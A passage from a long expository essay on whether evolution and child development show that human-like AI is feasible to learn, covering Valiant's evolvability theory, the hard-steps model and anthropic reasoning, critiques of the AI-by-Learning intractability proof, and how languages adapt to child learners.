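A monotone conjunction is a rule that responds only when certain variables are all true. Suppose a cell should respond when proteins 1 and 4 are both present, but its current rule requires proteins 2 and 3. There are four proteins, and all 16 combinations are equally common. A mutation can add a protein to the rule, drop one, or swap one for another. Three mutations are enough to reach the ideal rule:

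| Mutation | Proteins the rule requires | Wrong responses out of 16 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Add 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Swap 3 for 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Drop 2 | 1, 4 | 0 | 1 |

Every step raises the score, so selection can follow this path without foresight. A mutation that dropped protein 3 at the start would lower performance to 0, and selection would eliminate it.

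Valiant proves that a similar path exists for any number of variables n if all combinations are equally common. There are 2ⁿ possible rules, but each generation needs only about n² variants, and the number of generations grows roughly as n log(n/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

The method can get stuck if rules may also require a protein to be absent. A rule with many wrong requirements and an ideal rule with many requirements both almost never respond, so they agree nearly all the time and no small change makes a noticeable improvement. Evolution can avoid this if it starts from a rule with no requirements.

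### Why parity does not evolve

Parity rules, which depend on whether a secret subset of the bits has an odd sum, offer no such path. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a candidate that is wrong about one position in a hundred has a performance of 0, the same as one wrong about fifty.

Candidates of another form wouldn't help. For any function with two possible outputs, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parity rules add up to 1. So at most 10,000 parity rules can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with it. With 100 bits there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ parity rules, so the chance that a given variant scores 0.01 or more against a randomly chosen one is less than one in 10²⁶. Selection therefore has almost no difference in score to act on, and this would be true even if P = NP.

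Gaussian elimination can still find the subset of variables that defines a parity function from individual, error-free examples, so parity is learnable even though it is not evolvable. Valiant also proves that every evolvable class is PAC learnable, because a learner can use random labelled examples to estimate each variant's performance and imitate selection. He accepts that parity looks biologically unnatural, and thinks his theory predicts this.

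### Learning from correlations alone

The computer scientist Michael Kearns had already studied learners that never see individual examples. They make statistical queries, such as "What fraction of examples have the label 1 and more than half their bits set to 1?", and receive approximate answers. A correlational query is more limited, because the learner can only propose a function and receive its approximate correlation with the target. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* calls correlational queries performance queries, because the answer is the proposed function's performance.

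In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can learn efficiently from correlational queries. Any evolvable class can be learned this way because testing a variant amounts to making such a query. To prove the converse, Feldman turned any learner of this kind into a process of mutation and selection. In outline, the genome records earlier results, and the mutation procedure uses them to decide what to try next.

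If the distribution of situations is known, correlational queries are as powerful as statistical ones. The answer to a statistical query is made up of a part that depends only on the inputs, which the learner can compute, and a correlation with the labels. If the distribution is unknown, the learner cannot compute the first part. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) proves that even conjunctions are not evolvable over every distribution. They are evolvable over some non-uniform distributions. *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (Diochnos, 2021) reports that Valiant's method works whenever each variable is true independently with the same fixed probability.

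In 2011 Varun Kanade added recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, to the model. He showed that it can greatly reduce the number of generations needed for some evolvable classes, though it requires a larger population. Recombination doesn't make parity evolvable.

### Climbs that take too long

Valiant requires evolution to come close to the ideal function. A weaker requirement is that it reach a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation improves. Biologists have traditionally assumed that populations reach one quickly if nothing interferes with selection. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, argues that on some fitness landscapes, which assign a fitness to every genotype, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in polynomial time. This argument depends on an unproven assumption similar to P ≠ NP, but theorists can construct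 specific examples of long climbs without that assumption.

Long series of improvements are possible because the effect of one gene can depend on others, so one improvement can make it worthwhile to undo an earlier one. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes a landscape with 4n + 1 genes, each with two variants, on which a population can take 10 × 2ⁿ − 9 improving steps. That is 10,231 steps with 41 genes and more than ten million with 81. But the first and last genotypes differ in only one gene, so a single mutation in that gene would have had the same result.

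According to *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth* (Kaznatcheev, 2024), a fitness landscape has no long climbs if each gene has two variants and the genes interact only in pairs that form a tree, without loops. With more complex interactions, even a population that always takes the best available mutation may need exponentially many steps. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes landscapes with a starting point from which every climb is exponentially long.

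These results matter less for the existence argument than they seem to, because the argument only requires evolution to have produced a brain that works, even if some mutation could still improve it. A population that never reaches a peak can keep improving, and Kaznatcheev thinks this is how evolution can remain open-ended on a finite landscape. He suggests that hard landscapes may occur in nature, including among animals for which learning is costly, but leaves open how common they are.

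### Finding a new gene

Sometimes selection cannot guide a population toward a gene, because the gene is useless until it is nearly complete. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long a population would need to find such a gene by chance. In its model, a sequence works if it differs from some central sequence in at most a certain fraction of its positions, and all other sequences are equally useless.

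A random DNA sequence differs from the centre of the region of working sequences in about three-quarters of its positions. The expected search time grows polynomially with the length of the gene if the region extends that far, and exponentially if it is smaller.

Suppose a gene has 1,000 letters, about the average for bacteria, and 300 of them are wrong. A random mutation has a 70 per cent chance of changing a correct letter. It has a 30 per cent chance of changing a wrong letter, but only one of the three possible replacements is right, so the chance of a repair is 10 per cent. The mutation is therefore seven times as likely to move the gene away from the correct sequence as towards it.

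A polynomial number of populations searching in parallel is too few to offset an exponentially small chance of success. Recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length. Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution succeeds through what they call a regeneration process. Gene duplication, for example, might keep producing spare copies of an existing gene that are only a few mutations away from a new function. Most copies drift away from that function, but new ones keep appearing at the same starting point.

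If a copy of 1,000 letters needs k particular changes, the chance that its next k mutations are the right ones is k!/3,000ᵏ:

| Changes needed | Chance per copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| 3 | 1 in 4.5 billion |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²⁸ |

For any fixed k, the number of copies needed grows only polynomially with the length of the gene. But in practice the process works only if k is very small. It also depends on evolution having already solved a similar problem.

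Valiant likewise thinks that complex organisms evolve in stages. Functions that evolved earlier become variables for later ones, so simple rules can build up into a circuit of any complexity, as long as each new layer is useful by itself. He credits a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and earlier stages with keeping each target evolvable. This gives some content to the "friendly" world that Rich and colleagues suggested, in which problems would come in an order that made each one easy once the previous one was solved. Nobody has shown that the problems solved in evolving the human brain came in such an order.

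### How realistic the model is

A polynomial bound can still be far too large for a real population. Valiant's proof for conjunctions uses about (n/ε)⁶ sampled situations for each variant. With 100 variables and an ε of 0.1, that is 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors. If 10,000 individuals with the same variant shared these situations equally, each would have to meet about 45,000 a second for 70 years. Fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that animals could evolve such a conjunction in the time available.

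In another respect the model is too generous, because it lets mutation be any efficient randomised program, including one that keeps records and works out what to test next, as in Feldman's proof. Real mutations are mostly copying errors. Results about what can't evolve are therefore more convincing than results about what can, since they hold even for unrealistically powerful mutation. Diochnos partly addresses this problem by proving that conjunctions still evolve under a more natural kind of mutation, though only for some values of the probability that a variable is true.

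Recent work has not tested the model on living organisms. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) tests six classes of functions on a computer and describes the model as "underexplored from an empirical standpoint". Such a simulation can show which functions evolve under Valiant's rules, but not whether nature follows those rules. *Universal Imitation Games* (2024) omits a detailed discussion of the model because the model may rest on ad hoc assumptions about evolution.

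### Evolving a learner

If Valiant's model is right, evolution can't reliably solve any class of problems that is too hard for a PAC learner. But any single function that a computer can calculate quickly forms an evolvable class by itself, because the mutation program could simply output it. Someone making the existence argument therefore learns almost nothing by inferring that the human brain belongs to some evolvable class, and so to a learnable one. The inference would mean more if someone could specify a broad class of possible brains in advance and prove that selection can find any of them.

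Evolution could produce a learning procedure, so it may not have had to find everything a person knows. Selection can't efficiently find an arbitrary parity rule, but an organism that had evolved Gaussian elimination could learn any such rule within its lifetime from error-free examples. In the theorems of Rich and colleagues, too, the only kind of mind that was easy to evolve was a general-purpose problem solver.

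This advantage is probably smaller than parity suggests, because labels outside mathematics often contain errors. Speed is a more dependable advantage. A child can correct a mistake in seconds by using the details of what happened, whereas selection acts on one overall result from a whole life.

Valiant regards a person's knowledge as the sum of what they have learned since conception and what their ancestors learned over billions of years. He concludes that building a system with human-level abilities may require training data that covers both. In his model, a learner could imitate each stage of evolution if it had examples labelled with the best response for an organism at that stage, but records of modern human behaviour don't contain those examples.

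## Whether our own existence biases the evidence

The evolutionary version of the existence argument assumes that evolution produced the human brain without extraordinary luck. A sceptic can deny this and accept the unlikely half of Guerzhoy's dilemma. Evolution may have failed to produce such a brain on nearly every planet where it was possible, and those planets would have no one to observe the failure.

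If the organisers of a lottery put all the players to sleep before the draw and woke only the winners, a player who woke up would know that she had won. She couldn't easily tell from this whether one ticket in ten won or one in a billion, since any player who woke would be a winner in either case. A bystander who picked her out in advance and then saw her win would have good evidence that winning was easy. The player's evidence is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. People who ask how easily evolution produces minds seem to be in the player's position.

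In an online post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy conjectures that the difficulty of finding an intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. Evolution's chance of finding one would then have been "insanely low", but in an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere, and people would live there. In Kosoy's scenario, a complicated "hard" module appeared by luck in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee, and ordinary selection then improved the simpler parts of the brain around it. Kosoy offers no proof of the conjecture, and later added that the post's treatment of selection effects was "unforgivably oversimplified".

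### Two rules for reasoning from existence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses about how easily human-level intelligence evolves. Under the first, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. Under the second, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. Whether human existence favours the first hypothesis depends on a disputed question about how observers should reason about their own existence.

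According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you later learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. The odds you should give are:

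| | Before you learn the number | After you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| SSA with SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

With SSA alone, your existence is no evidence about the coin, but a low number favours heads, because everyone has a low number after heads and only one person in a hundred does after tails. With SIA, your existence favours tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. A low number then cancels this advantage.

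The two rules lead to different conclusions about evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members live on planets where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. Under SSA alone, human existence is therefore no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under SIA, our existence favors the easy hypothesis, because that hypothesis implies that many more planets have observers like us. This multiplies its odds by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no plausible biological evidence for the hard hypothesis could outweigh.

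SIA would thus rescue the evolutionary version with almost no evidence from biology, which is a reason to distrust SIA here. Anyone who accepts SIA and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that such a universe exists. SIA also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because intelligence that evolved very quickly would usually appear on planets younger than the Earth. People who reject SIA must base the case against extreme luck on the history of life.

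### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took roughly as long to evolve as the Earth can support life. On current estimates, evolution took about four billion years, and the brightening Sun will end complex life in about another billion. Biology determines how long intelligence takes to evolve, and the physics of stars determines how long a planet stays habitable, so Carter saw no reason for the two periods to match. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, people should find themselves on a younger Earth. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will evolve on only a few planets, mostly late in their habitable periods. Carter therefore concluded that most planets like the Earth never produce intelligence.

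*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), a paper about the origin of life, defends the assumption that unrelated timescales rarely match. It compares the Earth's orbital period, which depends on gravity, with the half-lives of about 3,000 kinds of radioactive nucleus, which depend on nuclear forces. Only 38 of the half-lives are similar in length to the orbital period. But this supports Carter only if the evolution of life and the development of its planet are unrelated.

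Carter explained the delay by supposing that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a step as hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. If a planet is habitable for T years and a hard step takes far longer than T on average, the chance of the step happening in any given million years is tiny, but almost the same throughout those T years. On the rare planets where the step happened, it is therefore about equally likely to have happened at any time in that period.

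If n such steps must happen in order, their dates on successful planets are distributed like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, so the average gap is T/(n + 1). This doesn't depend on how long a step would take on average without the deadline.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, consider four possible hard steps in a window of 5.2 billion years. The expected gap is 5.2/5, or 1.04 billion years. Their dates give these gaps:

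| Period | Length (billion years) |
|---|---|
| Habitable Earth to first life | 0.4 |
| First life to complex cells | 2.0 |
| Complex cells to sexual reproduction | 0.6 |
| Sexual reproduction to human intelligence | 1.2 |
| Human intelligence to the end of the window | 1.0 |

The match is reasonable, since random gaps here have a standard deviation of about 0.85 billion years. But we can't tell from the gaps how lucky the Earth was. If each step took 100 billion years on average, about one planet in three million would complete all four. If each took a million billion years, only about one in 3 × 10²² would, but the average gaps on the successful planets would be the same.

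The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks by trial and error. Suppose three of the locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about people who opened every lock within an hour. In those attempts, the three locks will each have taken about the same time, and replacing one with a lock that takes a million years on average would make no visible difference.

The model does limit the number of hard steps. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable window. On planets that complete n hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is about 0.8ⁿ, which is 41 per cent for four steps and 21 per cent for seven, but only two in ten billion for a hundred. So evolution almost certainly didn't depend on luck at hundreds of separate points. Two lucky steps in recent human ancestry are also unlikely. If the last of four hard steps has just happened,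 the chance that another fell within the past six million years is about 0.4 per cent. One lucky step after the split from chimpanzees, as in Kosoy's scenario, remains possible.

### What the dates can show

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates to estimate how difficult the steps were. They began with a prior that gave equal weight to every tenfold range of average times, from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then calculated how likely the dates were for each combination of times, counting only planets where intelligence appeared before the window closed. For the four steps above, the weight shifted as follows:

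| Chance that a planet like the Earth completes all four steps | Weight before the dates | Weight after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

There are very roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so the result suggests that people may be alone in it. If so, our existence would be the kind of lucky event that the sceptic's argument requires.

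The dates support only part of this conclusion. They make very fast steps unlikely, because a step that usually takes a million years would not have taken a billion. But they fit an average of 10¹² years about as well as one of 10¹⁹, so the probability assigned to the slowest times comes from the prior. If no step could take longer than about four billion years on average, half of the probability would fall on chances above 10 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a limit is unrealistically low, though nobody has measured these times.

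Life's early appearance on Earth also leaves the probability of the first step uncertain. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that people could exist only on planets where life began early enough to leave time for the later steps. Spiegel and Turner found that the single case on Earth is consistent with the origin of life being either nearly certain or astronomically improbable.

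Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject Carter's assumption that the pace of evolution is independent of changes in the planet. They argue that people appeared late because the Earth became suitable for them late. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level of atmospheric oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so people could not have lived on the Earth for the first 91 per cent of its history.

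They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired the ability to photosynthesise about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did and independently of them. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would probably never have recognised them as a second case. The first lineage to make a step may also prevent others from repeating it by taking the available resources or changing the environment.

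Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. A lack of oxygen can explain why people did not appear earlier, but the remaining steps may still have been hard once there was enough of it. If human intelligence became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another billion, people arrived 29 per cent of the way through that window. That timing is unsurprising for an easy step, and 29 per cent of planets that completed one hard step within the window would do so by then. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen and for vertebrates on land. It gave much more weight to fast steps, but over 60 per cent of the weight still fell on chances below one in 10¹². We therefore can't tell from timing alone whether people arose through the extreme luck the sceptic proposes or through ordinary evolution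 on a slowly changing planet.

### Minds that evolved more than once

Intelligence that evolved independently of ours, as in octopuses, is better evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among the observers' ancestors.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in tool use and sense of number. Apes are weaker evidence because chimpanzees share most of their evolutionary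 history with humans, so any luck in that history would have benefited both.

If a wormlike ancestor took a million billion years on average to evolve a brain like an octopus's, the chance of this happening in a particular lineage within 560 million years would be about one in two million. Since it did happen in the octopus lineage, which is outside human ancestry, such a long average time is very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this reasoning and say that a second independent case of any step would rule out that step being extremely improbable.

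In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three ways to interpret these animals:

- Human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve.
- The step from a crow's or an octopus's intelligence to a human's is hard.
- The common ancestor already had a rare kind of nervous system that was easy to extend.

Convergence can't rule out the last possibility, because all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which that ancestor already had. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that the brains work in similar ways. An octopus's brain may be like a chess program, which performs well at some tasks but can't easily develop into a human-like mind.

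The gap between crows and people is the more serious limitation, since the existence argument is about human cognition. Mills and colleagues stress that other animals use tools, solve problems and pass on some learned behaviour, but no other living species has a language like ours or has built up technology over many generations. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that symbolic language and the genetic code were the two hardest thresholds in the history of life. A code and its interpreter are each useless without the other, so both must develop together. This could make language hard to evolve, but it doesn't give the odds, and a crude code might help a little from the start.

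The fact that language arose only once is also weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, because humans may have filled the niche for a talking, tool-using species and kept others out. If the first such species usually does this, observers will usually find no other species on their planet as intelligent as they are, even if their kind of intelligence evolves easily.

### Luck and the child

The childhood version of the existence argument would hold even if evolution had been extremely lucky. In a comment on Kosoy's post, a reader objects that evolution had to succeed only once, whereas "ontogeny [the development of an individual] gets it right over and over again". The selection effect guarantees that anyone who asks about language has learned one, but it doesn't guarantee that almost everyone else has too. If children needed a one-in-a-million coincidence to learn to speak, almost no one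 would be able to.

However, the same evolutionary history produced the brains that all these children start with. A lucky event with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to about 3,300 bits of information, which is less than half a kilobyte and a tiny fraction of what a genome can hold. Every child could inherit that information, but an engineer could never find it by guessing. Kosoy therefore expects that anyone who wants to build such a mind will have to reverse-engineer the human brain.

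## Whether children solve the problem the proofs describe

According to the existence argument, children are a counterexample to the 2024 proof. This is true only if they solve AI-by-Learning (the problem in the proof) or a problem at least as hard.

### The engineer's task and the child's

The two tasks differ in almost every respect:

| | AI-by-Learning | Childhood |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner receives | Error-free records of situations and what people did in them | Noisy speech, other sights and sounds, and the results of its own actions |
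| What it starts with | Any learning method | An inherited brain |
| What counts as success | A program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance | Growing into a competent member of a community |
| What it must be able to learn | Every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently | The language and way of life of the community it grows up in |
| Who chooses the examples | Chance | Chance, the child and other people |
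| What limits it | Polynomial time and a program of at most K bits | One childhood and one brain |

van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easy on purpose. The records contain no mistakes or irrelevant details, and the engineer knows that a good enough program exists. Real engineers work with messier data, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that their proof gives a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data.

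A child's data are messy too. If the formal problem were easier than the child's in every row of the table, children would be doing something harder than a task that is infeasible according to the theorem. The theorem or the assumption behind it would then have to be false.

But the formal problem is much harder in one respect, because its learner must cope with every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy points out that making a problem easier in some ways doesn't give a lower bound on the original problem's difficulty if the new problem is harder in other ways. To establish such a bound, van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that learning from an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from human behaviour, and they haven't done so.

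Children can learn from more than one distribution, since a baby can learn any human language. But nobody expects a child to learn a noisy parity rule on 1,000 bits from examples, and no one has to learn one to become a normal adult.

### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy traces the problem to how the symbol D is used. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviour. In the proof, they take a learner that supposedly works on D and run it on strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which they describe as "a somewhat unnatural problem" with no special connection to human cognition. A learner that works on human behaviour might fail on those strings, and that would not contradict anything.

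The proof is valid if the learner must succeed on every distribution, and according to Guerzhoy the paper's appendix does require this. But then "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Researchers have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some of these functions are probably not learnable.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Situations such as photographs contain edges that form shapes and shapes that form objects, and behaviours such as chess moves nearly always obey the rules of the game. This structure lets a learner rule out most distributions before it sees any data.

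The same proof would apply to ImageNet, and Guerzhoy gives three possible explanations for why networks can classify its pictures anyway. The formal definition may not capture what people mean by "intractable", the proof may contain an error, or engineers may have succeeded at an intractable task. He considers the last a remote possibility for ImageNet, and it isn't a serious one for the simpler task of telling bright images from dark ones.

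ImageNet also shows why being free to use any method helps the engineer so little. Networks first did well on it with a convolutional design, whose built-in assumptions suit natural images. The engineer in the proof may choose any prior, but the method must then also work on distributions for which that prior is wrong, whereas a child's inherited prior only has to suit the human world.

The objection weakens both sides of the dispute. If the standard assumption about NP is true and a computer can simulate a child's learning efficiently, the theorem applies to children too, and there are distributions from which no child could learn. Children's success with ordinary human life is compatible with the theorem. But the theorem then doesn't show how hard it is to learn what children do learn, and the existence argument still holds as a claim about those things.

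### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy's critique appeared as a preprint in 2024. His 2026 paper on scepticism about language models lists it as an article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof. Van Rooij and Guest did not answer the objection when they restated the result for psychologists in 2026.

One possible answer is that the theorem allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy finds this suggestion in the 2024 paper and in a social media post by van Rooij. He replies that the restriction excludes very little. A computer can easily sample sentences made of randomly chosen words, although people hardly ever speak like that. It can also label strings with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody knows how to recover it from the output. Nobody has shown that ordinary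 human behaviour contains anything similar.

A defender of the proof could argue that people can follow any procedure, so records of human behaviour would include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary algorithms, including ones that are infeasible to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves mention the common assumption that a person with pen and paper could in principle compute anything computable.

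Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. People need to write down intermediate steps, and if the records include those steps, the algorithm may be easy to learn. People may also use only algorithms that someone has already described, or close variants. If a complete set of records contained working code for each of these algorithms, a learner could probably use that code.

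Hiding the right information can still make the records unlearnable. Suppose someone encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret string of random bits used only once. They add each bit of the pad to the matching bit of the message, with 1 + 1 = 0, so the message 1011 and the pad 0110 give 1101. An observer who doesn't know the pad can't predict the output, even with unlimited computing time, because every output is equally likely. A child couldn't predict it either, but this doesn't affect whether the child can learn to think. Guerzhoy therefore asks anyone who repairs the proof in this way to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself.

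Even if an interesting part of human behaviour were unlearnable, a program could still succeed by the proof's own definition, which averages over all situations. Suppose there are two possible behaviours in each situation, one of them human-like, and that in a tenth of situations it is completely unpredictable which one that is. A program that is right half the time in those situations and 60 per cent of the time in the rest is right 59 per cent of the time overall, which is comfortably above chance and so counts as a success.

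### When a constant reply is enough

van Rooij and colleagues require so little accuracy because a hardness result is stronger if even a poor imitation is infeasible. On the worst distributions, it is. On human behaviour, the same low standard may make the problem trivial.

Suppose each situation is a typed question and each behaviour is a string of 20 characters, with eight bits per character. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible strings, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Even if a billion replies to each question would count as human-like, a random string would be one of them only about once in 10³⁹ attempts. But if a person might say "I don't know" in reply to one question in twenty, a program that always types it gives a human-like answer 5 per cent of the time. That is far above chance, and the engineer could write the program without looking at any data.

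van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing AI systems fail to meet the low standard in their theorem. This would follow if human behaviour were one of the hard distributions, but on any distribution like the one above, a single fixed sentence meets the standard. The example does nothing to show that a machine can learn to behave like a person. It shows that the formal definition doesn't capture what people mean by human-like when the data come from people.

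A stricter definition would be closer to what children achieve, but it would also make the problem harder, perhaps infeasible. However, a proof would have to use facts about human behaviour, and Guerzhoy points out that this requires a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. He also accepts that good priors for learning human behaviour may never be found.

### Becoming one person

A child has to become a person, and she can do that in many ways without matching a record of human behaviour. For example, a child who grows up to like porridge when everyone around her prefers eggs hasn't failed to learn something.

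How much this separates her from the formal learner depends on whose behaviour the records contain. Van Rooij and colleagues allow D to come from a single individual or from any finite group. If it comes from the child's mother, a reply counts as correct only if the mother might have given it. Even as an adult, the daughter would often fail this test, despite sharing her mother's language, half her genes and much of her experience. Children therefore provide no evidence that copying a particular person is feasible, since they grow up without doing it.

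The test is more lenient if the records come from a large group. The learner passes if, in each situation, it does something that someone in the group might do, even if it doesn't reproduce how often people do each thing. A grown child would usually pass, because whatever she does is something a person might do.

A program could pass this test without resembling any individual. It might say "none" when asked how many sisters it has, and "Anna" when asked for its sister's name. Both answers are common among people, but no honest person would give both. The formal test scores each situation separately, so it detects the contradiction only if a situation includes the earlier conversation. A child's answers have to fit a single life, because the people around her remember what she said.

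A child also has much less to learn. A large group includes surgeons, carpenters and speakers of languages she will never hear, and a system that imitated all of them well would have abilities that no individual has. Building a system with only one ordinary person's abilities would be easier. The existence argument supports the feasibility of that easier goal, but not of imitating the whole group, unless one treats a whole society as the learner.

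### Languages that children can learn

Part of what children learn may also have changed over time to suit them. Researchers who study cultural evolution point out that practices disappear if the next generation doesn't learn them, so a language has to be learnable to last.

A small example shows how this could favour some languages over others. Suppose a language names 100 objects, one for each combination of ten colours and ten shapes. Each generation is one learner, who hears the names of 50 randomly chosen objects and then has to name all 100 for the next learner.

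If the 100 names are unrelated, the learner can't work out the 50 she didn't hear and must make them up. Each original name has a one in two chance of surviving a generation. After five generations about three original names remain, and after ten, probably none.

Now suppose that each name consists of a word for the colour followed by a word for the shape. The learner then has only 20 words to learn, each of which occurs in ten of the 100 names. For any given word, the chance that all ten names are missing from her sample is about 0.06 per cent. She therefore has about a 99 per cent chance of hearing every word, and if she notices the pattern, she can reconstruct the whole language. Ten generations in a row would succeed about nine times out of ten.

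A language of unrelated names could also turn into a patterned one without anyone designing it. When the learner has to invent a name, she may reuse part of a name she has heard for a similar object. Some of these accidental patterns will help the next learner guess correctly, and those are the most likely to last.

Real communities put less pressure on a language than this chain does, because a child hears many speakers and can ask for a word she doesn't know. The pressure is weaker on common words, which every child hears often, than on rare ones. But children do seem to reshape what they hear. When children who hear only a degraded language create a well-structured one, as Bowers reports, the next generation hears the better version.

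If languages have adapted to learners, children are unlikely to meet distributions like those in the hardness proofs. Children could not learn a grammar whose rules were hidden by long secret keys, as in Hirahara's construction, so they would not pass it on. The fit between children and their languages then requires neither remarkable luck nor a detailed grammar supplied by evolution, because languages could change much faster than brains.

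But languages have adapted specifically to human learners. A machine with different biases might not learn them as easily, and the experiments with altered English suggest that what is simple for a network may differ from what is simple for a child. An engineer still benefits from the regularities that generations of children have left in the language, to the extent that the machine can detect them.

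### What does not adapt to the learner

Learning a convention is partly a matter of agreeing with other people. If all the children in a village make the same mistake about a plural, their version will become correct once they are the only speakers left. A shared mistake about which mushrooms are poisonous would remain a mistake, because agreement doesn't change which mushrooms are poisonous.

This limits how much of cognition the argument can explain. It applies well to language, manners, games and the rules of exchange, where a learner succeeds by guessing what other learners would guess. It doesn't apply to how objects fall, whether a number is prime or which plan will get a boat across a river. People can't make those answers easier, although they can choose an easier notation for arithmetic.

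Skills for dealing with the natural world can take much longer to master than language. Children can hold a conversation within a few years, but people in hunter-gatherer societies often don't reach their peak as foragers until they are over 20. Some of the delay must come from physical growth, since a small child can't draw a strong bow. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat the speed of language learning as typical of cognition as a whole.

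Much of what a child must learn about the physical world may still be easy because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to fit nervous systems to it. Animals had to move around, find food and avoid predators long before anyone spoke. Algebra and physics are far too recent for that explanation. Most people who know them learned them from others, and a child who had to work them out from random observations would almost certainly fail.

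## What active exploration adds to learning

Children seldom have to rely on random observations alone. A toddler who wonders whether a cup will bounce can drop it. In learning theory, this is a query, a question or experiment that the learner chooses. The engineer in AI-by-Learning can't make queries, only draw more records. If queries make learning much easier, children might succeed at a task that is infeasible to learn from records, even with the same amount of data.

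### Queries that save examples

Suppose a million stones lie in order of weight, and a bell rings when anyone puts a stone heavier than some threshold on a plate. A learner looking for the threshold can start by testing the middle stone. If the bell rings, the threshold is in the lighter half, and otherwise it is in the heavier half. Each test halves the possibilities, so 20 tests are enough to find the threshold's place in the line, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

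A learner who gets random stones can guess that the threshold lies just below the lightest stone that has rung the bell. This guess is wrong about more than a fraction ε of the stones only if none of the m examples came from the fraction ε just above the true threshold. The chance of that is at most e^(−εm), so (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples are enough for a failure rate of δ. With 99 per cent confidence, the two learners compare as follows:

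| Error allowed | Chosen tests | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | about 4.6 million |

Most random examples are useless here, because someone who knows that a three-kilogram stone rings the bell learns nothing from a four-kilogram one.

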